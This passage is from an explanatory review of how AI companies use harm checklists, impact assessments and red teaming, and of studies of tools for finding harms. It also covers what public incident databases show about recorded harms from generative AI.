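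The hardest step was turning a question into a task with an owner and a deadline. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. For the pharmacy chatbot, the question might remind someone of patients who can't type and will lose the telephone service. The team would still have to devise a task, such as keeping a staffed phone number on every screen, and find money for the staff.

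This work had a benefit that a ready-made list might not provide. One participant, who led data science projects in healthcare, began each project with a session on the ethics checklist. If someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer to the reason it had agreed on. Other participants thought working through the items together would give engineers, managers and lawyers a shared vocabulary and make them more likely to notice harms without being prompted.

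The generality that practitioners complain about is therefore only partly a design flaw. If an outside expert wrote a list tailored to the pharmacy chatbot, the team would save time but might learn less. But general lists depend on someone having the time and skill to adapt them. In the 2020 study, participants from start-ups said they had no formal process for any part of software development, so a checklist would have no existing process to fit into.

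The checklist is also hard to apply to generative AI products built on someone else's model. It covers development from the first idea through the choice of data to release, but companies building these products join partway through. Madaio and colleagues expect such teams will have to decide for themselves which items are irrelevant, impossible or another organisation's responsibility. For example, the makers of the pharmacy chatbot couldn't assess the training data because they had never seen it.

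Researchers have begun to design aids for particular applications, fields or stages of development, and Deng and colleagues counted 19 papers that proposed one. One team designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance specialists, and it won praise for matching the EU's AI Act while remaining practical. The praise is a good sign that people would use the template, but it doesn't show that the template would help them find more harms.

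A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. De Miguel Velázquez (2025) argues in *Beyond Templates* that impact assessments and similar tools are based on the assumption that everyone has the same idea of harm. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, she noticed that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias or people relying on AI too much. She suspects that personal experience, employers' norms and the news media shape these views, and has proposed a survey and interviews to test this.

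Her evidence so far is a classroom anecdote, but the problem is plausible. Two colleagues could both rate severity as "high", one thinking of a disaster and the other of a hundred slightly wrong answers, and a reviewer would see only the matching ratings.

### From a listed harm to a usable test

Representational harm, which includes stereotyping, appears on almost every list but can be hard to test for. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who measured this harm in products built on language models. Half worked at large technology companies, and the rest at start-ups, other large firms and a non-profit organisation.

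The researchers grouped the obstacles into four types:

- **The public tests themselves.** Eleven of the 12 practitioners doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to, and eleven found them too general. Some data sets, for instance, were no use for customer-service chats, and some labelled text as hate speech without recording which group it attacked.
- **The conditions of product work.** Four practitioners needed firmer guarantees of quality than the measurements offered. Three mentioned data licences or security, and two had no time to search for suitable tests.
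- **The nature of language models.** Six were uncomfortable with public tests because a model might have seen the answers during training.
- **The nature of the harm.** Nine thought representational harm took more, or different, information to measure than harms such as privacy violations. Two saw less commercial reason to measure it.

The interviewers read out a list of possible problems, including validity and specificity, and asked about any that a participant hadn't mentioned. This probably raised the two scores of eleven. But participants put much less emphasis on other problems on the list, such as whether a test could cope with a growing workload, so the prompting can't fully explain those scores.

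The last type of obstacle includes colleagues' doubts that a listed harm is worth measuring. Some participants said that colleagues considered outright insults from modern models too unlikely to be worth testing for. Others found that colleagues saw no value in measuring a harm if nobody knew how to fix it. That is a poor reason to skip the test, since a company can still warn customers about a harm it can't fix, or decide not to release the product.

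### Working to the list under a deadline

Shelby and colleagues warned early on that a harm taxonomy could limit practitioners' imagination. Interviews with red teamers suggest this happens. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for technology companies.

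One participant worked at a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. Each member of his team monitored assigned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Testing against a list like this would miss a wrong dose of medicine, because "ten millilitres" is not a sensitive term.

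Late testing made matters worse, because serious faults found at that point are expensive to fix. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it came just before release. A tester at an outside firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. Another group of testers found that they could shut down the sensors feeding a weather forecasting system, and said that angry managers ordered them to stop the attacks.

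These accounts come from a small group, more than half of whom had done this work for less than a year, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. Late testing is much less specific to China. In the international studies, Deng and colleagues found that short deadlines often reduced bias testing to a superficial check, and they describe leaving RAI work until the end as a typical way for it to fail.

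Rushed or untrained practitioners can also end up using a tool to justify their model. In one study in the review, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. Participants in the 2020 workshops had similar fears. One thought any item with a numerical target would be easy to "game", and another recalled colleagues who believed that completing a security checklist had made their software secure.

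Madaio and colleagues left numerical targets out of their checklist and instead told teams to "scrutinize" a design or define their own criteria. This prompts discussion and gives teams no number to game. But it also makes it harder for a reviewer to say that a team has failed, and a hurried team could tick the box after a five-minute conversation.

### Work that falls between teams

In the 2024 interviews, participants mostly expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist because they already handled the legal paperwork. Participants were much less certain who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a release if it hadn't. Some wanted an approver with responsible AI training, but most said they had no colleague with enough expertise. One participant, who advised client companies, said the checklist template didn't improve because nobody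 was clearly responsible for it.

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards that senior leaders have set, and not as "gatekeepers" with independent authority to block a product, although engineers and ethics specialists often assume that the product manager decides. Many were unsure what responsible use of generative AI required, or thought that the responsibility was spread among many people.

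Managers could decide on their own to review work within the team or set standards for handling private data. They needed the organisation's backing for audits, bias tests, red teaming and release delays, which took more resources. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles on AI.

That figure is the largest of several estimates, and it comes from a survey at one point in time, so companies that were already careful may have had both better leaders and better practices. The researchers used logistic regression, which normally compares odds. If the fourteen is a ratio of odds, and 20% of managers follow a practice without such support, about 78% would follow it with support, which is roughly four times as many. The survey also included people who only used AI tools in their daily work, and their answers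 may have little bearing on the risks of a product.

Still, the finding fits the court records about Meta, in which safety staff proposed limits on chatbots and their superiors made the decision. It also casts some doubt on Microsoft's 2022 procedure, which has the product manager verify that the impact assessment is complete. A manager who doesn't feel entitled to block a release may check that the team has filled in every box and leave someone else to judge whether the answers are adequate.

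Companies, too, can each assume that another is responsible, since none of them sees the whole supply chain. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see who is responsible for what. The makers of the pharmacy chatbot might assume that the model's developer had tested medical answers, while the developer assumed that anyone selling to pharmacies would test them.

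### Symbolic compliance and the reply to it

The most serious criticism of forms and checklists is that they protect the company more than the public. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing what it does. They draw on research by Edelman, a legal scholar, into how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Because the law was vague, employers set up personnel procedures to show compliance. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of diligence, even where employers hadn't changed how they treated workers. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy law.

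The same could happen with generative AI. If the pharmacy chatbot injured a child, its makers could cite a completed impact assessment in their defence, even if nobody had acted on it. Deng and colleagues suggest that such a pattern may already be emerging. Practitioners in several studies feared that their own work was becoming box-ticking, and a participant in the 2024 interviews said that people treat a checklist as "busywork" when a compliance officer imposes it on every project. An engineer at a Chinese online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

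Defenders of formal requirements reply that without them the work often doesn't happen. A participant in the 2020 workshops explained that teams never have time for everything and, whatever their intentions, first drop the tasks that "aren't official processes". Another expected engineers to work hard at whatever process the company established. In later studies, practitioners used existing laws, and even laws that had not yet taken effect, to persuade their managers to pay for RAI work. The product managers' answers also support this view, since goodwill was enough for measures that needed few resources but not for audits or delays.

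This reply is convincing about what happens without a requirement, but too optimistic about how much a requirement helps. Deng and colleagues discuss a few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing, but they rarely provided systematic support or people qualified to do it, and the testing remained improvised. Later studies report more specialised staff across the industry, though still far fewer than build the products.

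A requirement therefore seems to secure time and staff only when someone senior funds them. It is still worth having, because employees can appeal to it when their company neglects it. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators focus less on exhaustive reports and instead make companies justify their trade-offs, record why they chose each mitigation, and show what they did about the risks they found.

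## Whether checklists and tools help teams find more harms

Few researchers have tested whether a checklist or tool helps a team notice more harms. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they examined. Most of the recent tests are of tools in which a language model suggests harms, and researchers often measure success by how many harms are listed.

People easily confuse four outcomes: listing more harms, listing harms that are more relevant, changing the design, and reducing harm to users. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's team tries a new tool and lists twelve harms instead of six. The extra six may be far-fetched. If they include the wrong dose, which could well happen with this product, the team has also listed a more relevant harm. The design changes only if the team acts on that entry, for example by passing questions about doses to a pharmacist.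 Users suffer less harm only if the transfer works, including at night.

### Two early tools

AHA! and Farsight relied on language models that are long outdated, so their performance in 2023 and 2024 doesn't show what such tools can do now. Their methods have lasted better, and researchers have built several later tools on them. For *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) drew up a grid for each of five imagined systems, which screened job applicants, assessed loans, moderated posts, checked employees' messages for toxic language and diagnosed disease. The rows of each grid listed the people and organisations the system might affect, and the columns listed ways it might go wrong.

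For each cell, the software generated a vignette, a short fictional situation with the ending left blank. In one, readers had to imagine being a job applicant whom the system had wrongly rated as unqualified, and complete the sentence "you may be harmed because". The researchers gave the vignettes to the language model GPT-3 and to 98 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

This produced 4,113 examples, of which the researchers judged 7% not meaningful. The crowd and GPT-3 each named about the same number of kinds of harm, and combining their answers gave more. For the system that checked messages, the crowd named an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected party, GPT-3 named 14.1, and the combined list had 19.2. But a combined list can't be shorter than either of the lists in it, and this one drew on six answers to each vignette, while the separate lists drew on three. Asking twice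 as many crowd workers would probably have produced some of the same gain. The sources did differ somewhat, though, with GPT-3 giving more examples of poor service and lost opportunities, and the crowd giving more examples of damaged reputations and stereotyping.

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine professionals with experience of responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each brainstormed harms for one of the systems and then looked through the AHA! list. All nine found sensible examples of harms they thought they would have missed, such as the stress on content moderators. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since anyone who reads hundreds of examples is likely to find a few new ones.

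*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reminds people to consider harms while they are writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. For example, if someone writes a prompt for an English-to-French translator, an alert symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking on it opens a sidebar with related news articles, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. From there the user can open a larger view to explore who might be affected and how. Farsight needs no separate meeting or form, which is attractive because practitioners often complain of lacking time.

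### More harms listed

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a tool for handing early design choices to colleagues without technical training. They grouped 18 practitioners into six teams whose members did not know each other. In each team, a developer drafted plans for three AI systems. A product manager and a designer then separately searched the plans for choices that could lead to harm.

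Each team used three tools. For one system, it used Google Docs with a table based on Microsoft's harms modeling guide. For another, it used a basic version of AI LEGO, which divides a plan into stages such as data, training and testing, and attaches questions to each stage. The third tool was the full version of AI LEGO, which also uses a language model to simulate how personas, or imaginary people, would react to the plan.

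The 12 reviewers found an average of 1.9 harmful choices with Google Docs, 3.7 with the basic version of AI LEGO and 5.6 with the personas. Every reviewer tried all three, in an order that varied between teams, so the differences probably don't come from practice or from some reviewers being more skilled. But AI LEGO had also prompted the developers to describe each stage of their plans, and reviewers complained of jargon and inconsistent structure only in the Google Docs plans. The questions may therefore explain only part of the increase, because people also find more faults in a plan they can follow.

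Tools like these may do little for people who doubt that responsible AI applies to their work. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that had templates, training and a supportive governance team. Its data scientists still skipped the fairness sections, and one team filled in the templates afterwards to satisfy clients. The researchers suspected that news reports about race and gender bias had led people to ignore other kinds of harm.

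They therefore had a language model write memorable stories about each practitioner's own product. In their example, repair-scheduling software postpones maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on the lift is trapped in it for hours.

To attract doubters, Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as one about model evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI, though a few got through. Each of the 29 participants answered two fairness questions from Microsoft's Impact Assessment Template about their own project. They answered the first without any stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave them either two memorable stories or two plain ones of similar length.

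| Average per participant | Plain stories | Memorable stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, first question → second | 7.5 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first question → second | 1.5 → 1.3 | 1.3 → 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second answer | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The paper's introduction gives a tenfold difference in time, but in the results the second group spent about twice as long on the second question. Plain stories didn't lengthen the list, so a company that only adds a few examples to its form may gain nothing. Everyone first answered the question without stories, so it's hard to say how much any story helps. That order doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since both followed it.

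The gain in variety is harder to interpret. The software deliberately spread the memorable stories over several types of harm, based partly on the AHA! categories, and the researchers then used the same categories to count the harms participants listed. Some participants may have listed a type of harm because they had just read about it. That still improves the form, but it is weaker evidence that they had begun to think for themselves. The kind of story made little difference among the five participants who already championed responsible AI.

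All these people worked alone, whereas companies often assess products in meetings. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 participants. Participants discussed a companion chatbot in six workshops and a system for allocating donated kidneys in the other four. Half of the groups had an AI assistant beside their shared board of sticky notes.

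Groups with the assistant listed 48% more "impacts" for the chatbot, but an impact could be a benefit, a risk or a mitigation. They listed 96 risks, compared with 80 in the groups without it, an increase of 20%. Benefits rose much more, from 29 to 68. For the kidney system, the paper reports 22% more impacts, but that figure matches the increase in benefits alone. The published counts of benefits, risks and mitigations add up to 41% more. The groups listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without it. Only two workshops with the assistant and two without it discussed the kidney system, so one talkative group could account for that difference.

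The chatbot workshops also compared a blank canvas with two structured methods that don't depend on AI. In one, the group traces chains of consequences from the product. In the other, it imagines what a particular person would see, think and feel. The structured methods did clearly better, and the researchers left the blank canvas out of the kidney workshops. A team could copy these methods fairly easily without special software.

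### More relevant harms listed

It matters who judges whether a listed harm is relevant. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts do this. Their tool, Privy, adapts Farsight's steps to privacy and adds a step for planning mitigations. The user describes a product, its possible uses and misuses, and the data it needs, then selects privacy risks from a list of twelve types and decides how to respond to them.

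The researchers recruited 24 practitioners who weren't privacy experts. Each assessed an imaginary product, either a meeting summariser or a social media feature that selects the audience for a post. Half used a version of Privy with suggestions from a language model, and half used a Google Docs template with the same steps. Everyone described three risks, so the study measured the quality of the risks and not the number found.

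Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports on a six-point scale without knowing which version had produced them. The risks averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity with the language model, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 with the template. The mitigation plans also scored higher on whether they addressed the risks, with 4.37 for the language model and 3.35 for the template, where 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 "slightly agree".

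This study is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve an assessment as well as lengthen it. However, no group worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the template is better than no tool. Participants also often put the model's suggestions straight into their reports, so the experts were partly grading the model's writing.

The practitioners rated the two versions about equally useful, but the experts saw a clear difference. The practitioners also considered their mitigations effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating across both versions was a lukewarm 3.86. Practitioners' satisfaction therefore seems a poor guide to quality, which is a reason for caution about studies in which they praise a new template.

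In the AI LEGO study, two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool each reviewer had used. On a four-point scale, the median likelihood was 2 with Google Docs, 3 with the basic version of AI LEGO and 3.25 with the personas. Severity didn't differ reliably. Wu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from real incidents, so they could have checked how many reviewers found the harm that actually occurred. They instead measured the number, likelihood and severity of harms, which depend more on the raters' opinions.

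Govers and colleagues paid people who worked in law or AI engineering to rate every idea from the brainstorming workshops. The raters judged chatbot risks from groups with the assistant to be somewhat more plausible than those from groups without it (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), and also more probable and more severe. For the kidney system, the assistant made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. The raters didn't need medical training either, so they may have struggled to recognise good ideas about the kidney system.

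Nahar and colleagues had a language model rate a sample of stories for relevance to the product. It rated 89% of the memorable stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the plain ones. Some of the memorable stories were also too dramatic to be believable. A story that engages a skeptic may therefore direct attention to a less likely harm, though the researchers didn't rate the relevance of the harms their participants listed.

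### Changed designs and less harm to users

| Study | More harms listed? | More relevant harms listed? | Changed design? | Less harm to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (AHA!) | Measured | Checked only that examples made sense and suited the system | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nahar and colleagues (stories) | Measured | Not measured | Self-reports from nine people | Not measured |
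| Wu and colleagues (AI LEGO) | Measured | Likelihood and severity, rated by two of the researchers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues (Privy) | Not measured | Rated by 13 outside experts | Written plans only | Not measured |
| Govers and colleagues (brainstorming) | Measured | Rated by paid annotators | Written ideas only | Not measured |

Only Nahar and colleagues asked what participants did once they were back at work. Two months after the experiment, they emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read memorable stories described practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adding safety checks before training a model. One said their team had rewritten its terms and conditions to set out safeguards. None of the three who had read plain stories reported a completed change. This is encouraging, but people who had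 made changes had more reason to reply, and nobody inspected the products.

The other studies ended before teams could act on the harms they found. Wu and colleagues had each team use AI LEGO only once, so the developers never revised their plans in response to the reviews. The interviews suggest that what happens to the findings depends on the company. One professional who tried AHA! imagined showing an executive 700 legal problems and getting a bigger budget. But a developer who used Privy expected that "none of these reports would reach leadership", because developers wouldn't want to admit what they had missed.

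No study measured whether checklists or tools reduced harm to users, and an hour-long exercise with an imaginary product can't show that. Researchers would have to follow many released products for months, some built with an aid and some without, and count harms that are rare and often go unreported.

### A language model in place of affected people

These tools all let teams consider affected people without contacting them. The pharmacy chatbot's team could question a simulated parent in minutes, while finding and paying real parents might take weeks. Most of the non-technical reviewers in the AI LEGO study said the personas helped them find more harms, especially when they worked alone or didn't know the subject. One said the personas had brought to mind effects on labour markets.

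But a model trained on existing text may mostly repeat harms that people have already written about. A real parent might know that the chatbot answers in millilitres while the cup in the medicine box is marked in teaspoons. A simulated parent might mention this or offer a general worry about accuracy. Wu and colleagues accept that their personas are unlikely to reveal blind spots that come from lived experience. In the brainstorming workshops, the risks people suggested were more often about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could do.

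The model kept writing familiar stories about race and gender when given simple instructions. Nahar and colleagues built software that made it consider less obvious people, showed it its earlier stories as examples to avoid, and picked from the most unusual results. This made the stories more surprising but required the model to process 46 times as much text.

Buçinca and colleagues added crowd workers for a similar reason, to bring in views from outside the development team. But the crowd workers were also imagining other people's lives. Of those who answered a question about whether AI had ever harmed them, only 15% believed it had.

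A second problem is that teams shift from thinking of harms themselves to reviewing a tool's suggestions. One of the professionals who tried AHA! feared that the job would become "filtering out what are the actionable harms". A Privy user found up to a dozen suggested risks a lot to keep in mind. Tired reviewers may also stop objecting. One workshop participant noticed that the group became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, as it usually is in companies.

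The designers disagree about how to reduce this work. Some of the professionals wanted AHA! to rank harms by severity, but Buçinca and colleagues were wary because a ranking depends on somebody's values. Nahar and colleagues had the model choose the two most severe stories. This makes their tool much easier to use, but it leaves the judgement of severity to the software, and a practitioner who sees two stories won't know what the model left out.

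The third danger is that a team uses the simulation as a reason not to consult anyone. None of these studies tested whether this happens, but it is plausible because Microsoft's 2022 form already lets a team list stakeholders and harms by brainstorming, and simulated reactions would make the list look better researched.

The designers' answers mostly concern when and how the model should contribute. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after a team has thought about harms itself, and advise against using it alone to fill in an assessment. In Privy, users must rate each suggested risk before adding it, and when they request mitigations, the model returns questions instead of solutions.

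The first version of Govers and colleagues' AI assistant added ideas every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version gave hints when asked, grouped similar notes, and found related incidents. Teams used it mainly when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. The researchers conclude that AI should stay in the background early on and do more of the sorting and refining later.

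These measures protect the team's own thinking, but a team could follow all of them, never speak to a parent, and still come away reassured. In the chatbot workshops, participants who had the assistant were less anxious afterwards and more willing to recommend the companion to friends or family, although their groups had listed more risks. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement. It would be one if the mitigations worked, but at that point they were only notes on a board. By contrast, 10 of Privy's 24 users saw more risks or fewer benefits in the product than before.

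Wu and colleagues call their personas a starting point, not a substitute for real stakeholders, and want future versions to include those stakeholders. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving the unfinished vignettes to people from the affected groups. This would keep the grid's structure and replace the guesswork. Another tool, WeAudit, has users look for harms themselves.

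## How the lists compare with recorded incidents

To study which harms occur, researchers mostly use public collections of incidents, since experiments can show only which harms people imagine. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) take submitted cases, usually based on news stories, and check them by hand. The AIAAIC collection has more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). A third collection, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, groups news reports automatically.

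### The 499 generative AI incidents

Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, manually selected 499 incidents from the first two collections in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's collection because nobody reviews its entries manually and the OECD defines an incident more broadly.

For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure. They practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled all disagreements by discussion. If a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst plausible one, so some of the counted harms may never have happened. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the case as if the advice had been wrong.

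*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of slides about the study by Li and Bickersteth, gives the full counts. The largest category was autonomy, with 178 of about 800 harms. The label is a little misleading, because nearly all of these were impersonation or people losing control over their creative work or likeness. Political and economic harms came next with 106, then harms from false information with 84. Only nine harms were physical, five of them deaths, and only two were environmental.

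Autonomy harms affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Reputational damage was the only category of harm that tended to affect those who had used or built the system.

Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, and 198 involved deliberate misuse, often with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Failures in development and testing contributed to 118, including 56 false answers. Design failures, mostly in how companies collected and used data, contributed to 112. Failures at release contributed to nine. In six of these, the developer hadn't anticipated a plausible use, and in three it hadn't made the system's abilities or limits clear. Some incidents are counted in more than one category. For example, when a Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the researchers coded the incident as a false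 answer and also as improper use, since he hadn't checked the citations.

False answers were the failure that most often harmed users, while most harm to non-users came from how other people used the system. But an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found that most of them harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain part of the difference.

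### How well people agree on the categories

The reliability of counts like these depends on the categories, and people don't always agree on which category fits. Abercrombie and colleagues tested agreement while building their taxonomy from the AIAAIC collection. Between February and April 2024, their volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds. The group used software to find where the answers diverged and to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They then revised the definitions that had caused problems.

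They expected the average score to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved, but didn't report that score. All the testers belonged to the working group, so the exercise can't show whether a product team seeing the categories for the first time would agree on them.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did publish agreement scores in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's collection and not all involving generative AI. On a sample of 150, alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure. By convention, firm conclusions need a score above 0.80, so the researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional. One difficulty was distinguishing improper use from malicious use.

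Language models may be more consistent. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had two of Anthropic's models sort incidents into 24 types of risk. The models' agreement with each other was between 0.88 and 0.90 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa. Two models from one company could make the same mistakes, but the larger one also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents.

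### What the records miss

The AIAAIC defines an incident as something "sudden". Harms that build up over months, such as isolation or the loss of a skill, have no obvious date and rarely make the news. Li and colleagues also expect sensational subjects such as deepfakes to be over-reported, and faults that companies find during development to be under-reported. Employees who use a chatbot against their employer's rules have good reason to hide it.

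Even a sudden, serious harm can go unrecorded. If the pharmacy chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose and the child was ill for two days, the parent might blame the fever rather than the dose. Nine recorded physical harms are therefore weak evidence that such injuries are rare. A team would be unwise to rank harms by how often they appear in the news.

Companies add little to the public record. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' main analysis. Companies also keep private records, but these have a different bias. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, weapons of mass destruction, and attacks that slip commands into a system. This probably reflects who submits reports, since security researchers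 look for faults they can demonstrate.

None of the public collections counts how often people use the products without harm, so the 108 impersonations can't be turned into a rate. The number of recorded incidents could rise because the products became more dangerous, more people used them or journalists took more interest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says researchers haven't agreed whether to count a repeated failure as one incident or many. The studies also draw on overlapping collections, so two studies with similar results don't independently confirm each other.

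### Recorded harms and listed harms

With those limits in mind, the counts can still show whether the companies' categories have a place for what people reported.

| Recorded harm | Times recorded by Li and colleagues | Coverage on the companies' public lists |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and identity theft | 108 | Good, mainly through rules against fraud and deception |
| Political manipulation | 95 | Good |
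| Loss of control over creative work or likeness | 69 | Partial; rules for users don't cover a company's own use of data |
| False beliefs | 68 | Partial; many entries require an intent to deceive |
| Toxic content | 48 | Good |
| Sexualization | 46 | Good |
| Flooding of places meant for human work | 26 | No clear match |
| Over-reliance and addiction | 2 | Late, but some companies now have specific requirements or tests |
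| Pollution and energy use | 2 | Mostly missing |
| Job loss | 1 | Mostly missing |

The best-covered harms are those in which a user of the product is the obvious wrongdoer, but covering these harms on paper may not prevent them. In the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A company's usage policy doesn't bind someone who runs such a model on their own computer and doesn't use the company's service.

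Harms from a company's own conduct fit these lists much less well. Problems with how developers collected and used data contributed to 86 incidents, including OpenAI's transcription of over a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4. A usage policy can forbid customers to infringe copyright, but it doesn't govern how the company trained the model. NIST's generative AI profile, however, does have a category for intellectual property.

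Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online forms. Li and colleagues found no existing category for this, so they added one for flooding. A single submission may break no rule and harm nobody, so a reviewer checking one output at a time would have no reason to object.

Abercrombie and colleagues compared their own categories with Microsoft's harms modeling guide and found no match for autonomy, reputational, financial or societal harms. Autonomy was the most frequently recorded category, though teams using the guide could add the missing harms themselves. The guide did cover environmental harm, which makes it an exception among the companies' lists.

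Security lists leave a different gap. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a widely used list of security risks for language models with a large set of incidents. The list didn't cover 2,394 of them, more than a third, including discriminatory hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition. The paper reasonably attributes this to the choice of incidents, since many didn't involve a language model and a security list was never meant to cover them. Using such a list would be a mistake only if a company treated it as a complete catalogue of harms.

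Companies listed on US stock markets also describe their risks in annual and quarterly filings. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had mentioned the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents in these filings. For half of the incidents, the company didn't mention the type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Coverage was 67% for system failures but only 2% for harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

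These filings are written for investors, so they are a poor guide to what product teams consider. Even when the researchers counted any mention of any AI harm as a match, the filings left 26% of the incidents uncovered.

### Whether most harms arise in interaction

De Miguel Velázquez argues that most real harms come from the interaction between people and AI, while safety evaluations concentrate on the model. The evidence for the first point depends heavily on what "interaction" means.

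In the broad sense, this layer covers everything that goes wrong in how people use or deploy a system. Li and colleagues largely place use-related failures there, and these contributed to about 60% of their incidents. Jiao and colleagues assigned one main failure to each of their 1,331 incidents. They attributed 779 to how organisations deployed and governed systems or designed them for people, and only 196 to the model's behaviour.

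The records give the claim much less support if interaction is taken in the narrow sense, meaning that someone trusts a system too much or becomes attached to it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker put only 42 of 1,498 incidents under human-computer interaction, compared with 567 under malicious actors, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Among the incidents involving children, over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design was the main failure in 146, or 11%. These harms are among the least likely to become news, so the low counts don't refute the claim.

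Even if most failures occur during use, changing the model may be the best way to prevent some of them. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use, but they conclude that the decisive control was the limit on what the app would generate. Testing the app's image model could have shown that it would produce such images.

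Jiao and colleagues' companion chatbot case supports De Miguel Velázquez better. A 14-year-old talked for months with a Character.AI persona before his death by suicide. They point out that in such a relationship no single reply needs to break a safety rule, so a test that scores replies one at a time can miss the danger. They coded the harm as loss of life, under physical harm, so someone counting only psychological harms in their data would overlook this case.

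The second part of the claim, about evaluations, has thinner support. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) cites other researchers who argue that current evaluations fit poorly with real harms and uses. Incident studies can't confirm this because they count harms, not tests. The criticism is also probably less fair to Microsoft and OpenAI now than it was two years ago. Microsoft reports that it has added tests on AI companionship and put more emphasis on measuring psychosocial risk. OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests, though only after releasing its August 2025 model.

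### Emotional reliance, from prediction to policy

DeepMind's researchers predicted in their early taxonomy that people would rely on human-like systems where this was unsafe. Public cases of emotional reliance came later, as did company tests and specific requirements.

| Year | Public cases | Changes by companies and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Critics objected that Koko, a mental health non-profit, had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people without their informed consent. Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. | |
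| 2024 | The 14-year-old who had used Character.AI died. | NIST included emotional entanglement in its generative AI profile. |
| 2025 | Reuters revealed Meta's rules allowing romantic conversations with children. | Meta removed those passages. OpenAI published its taxonomy of emotional reliance. |
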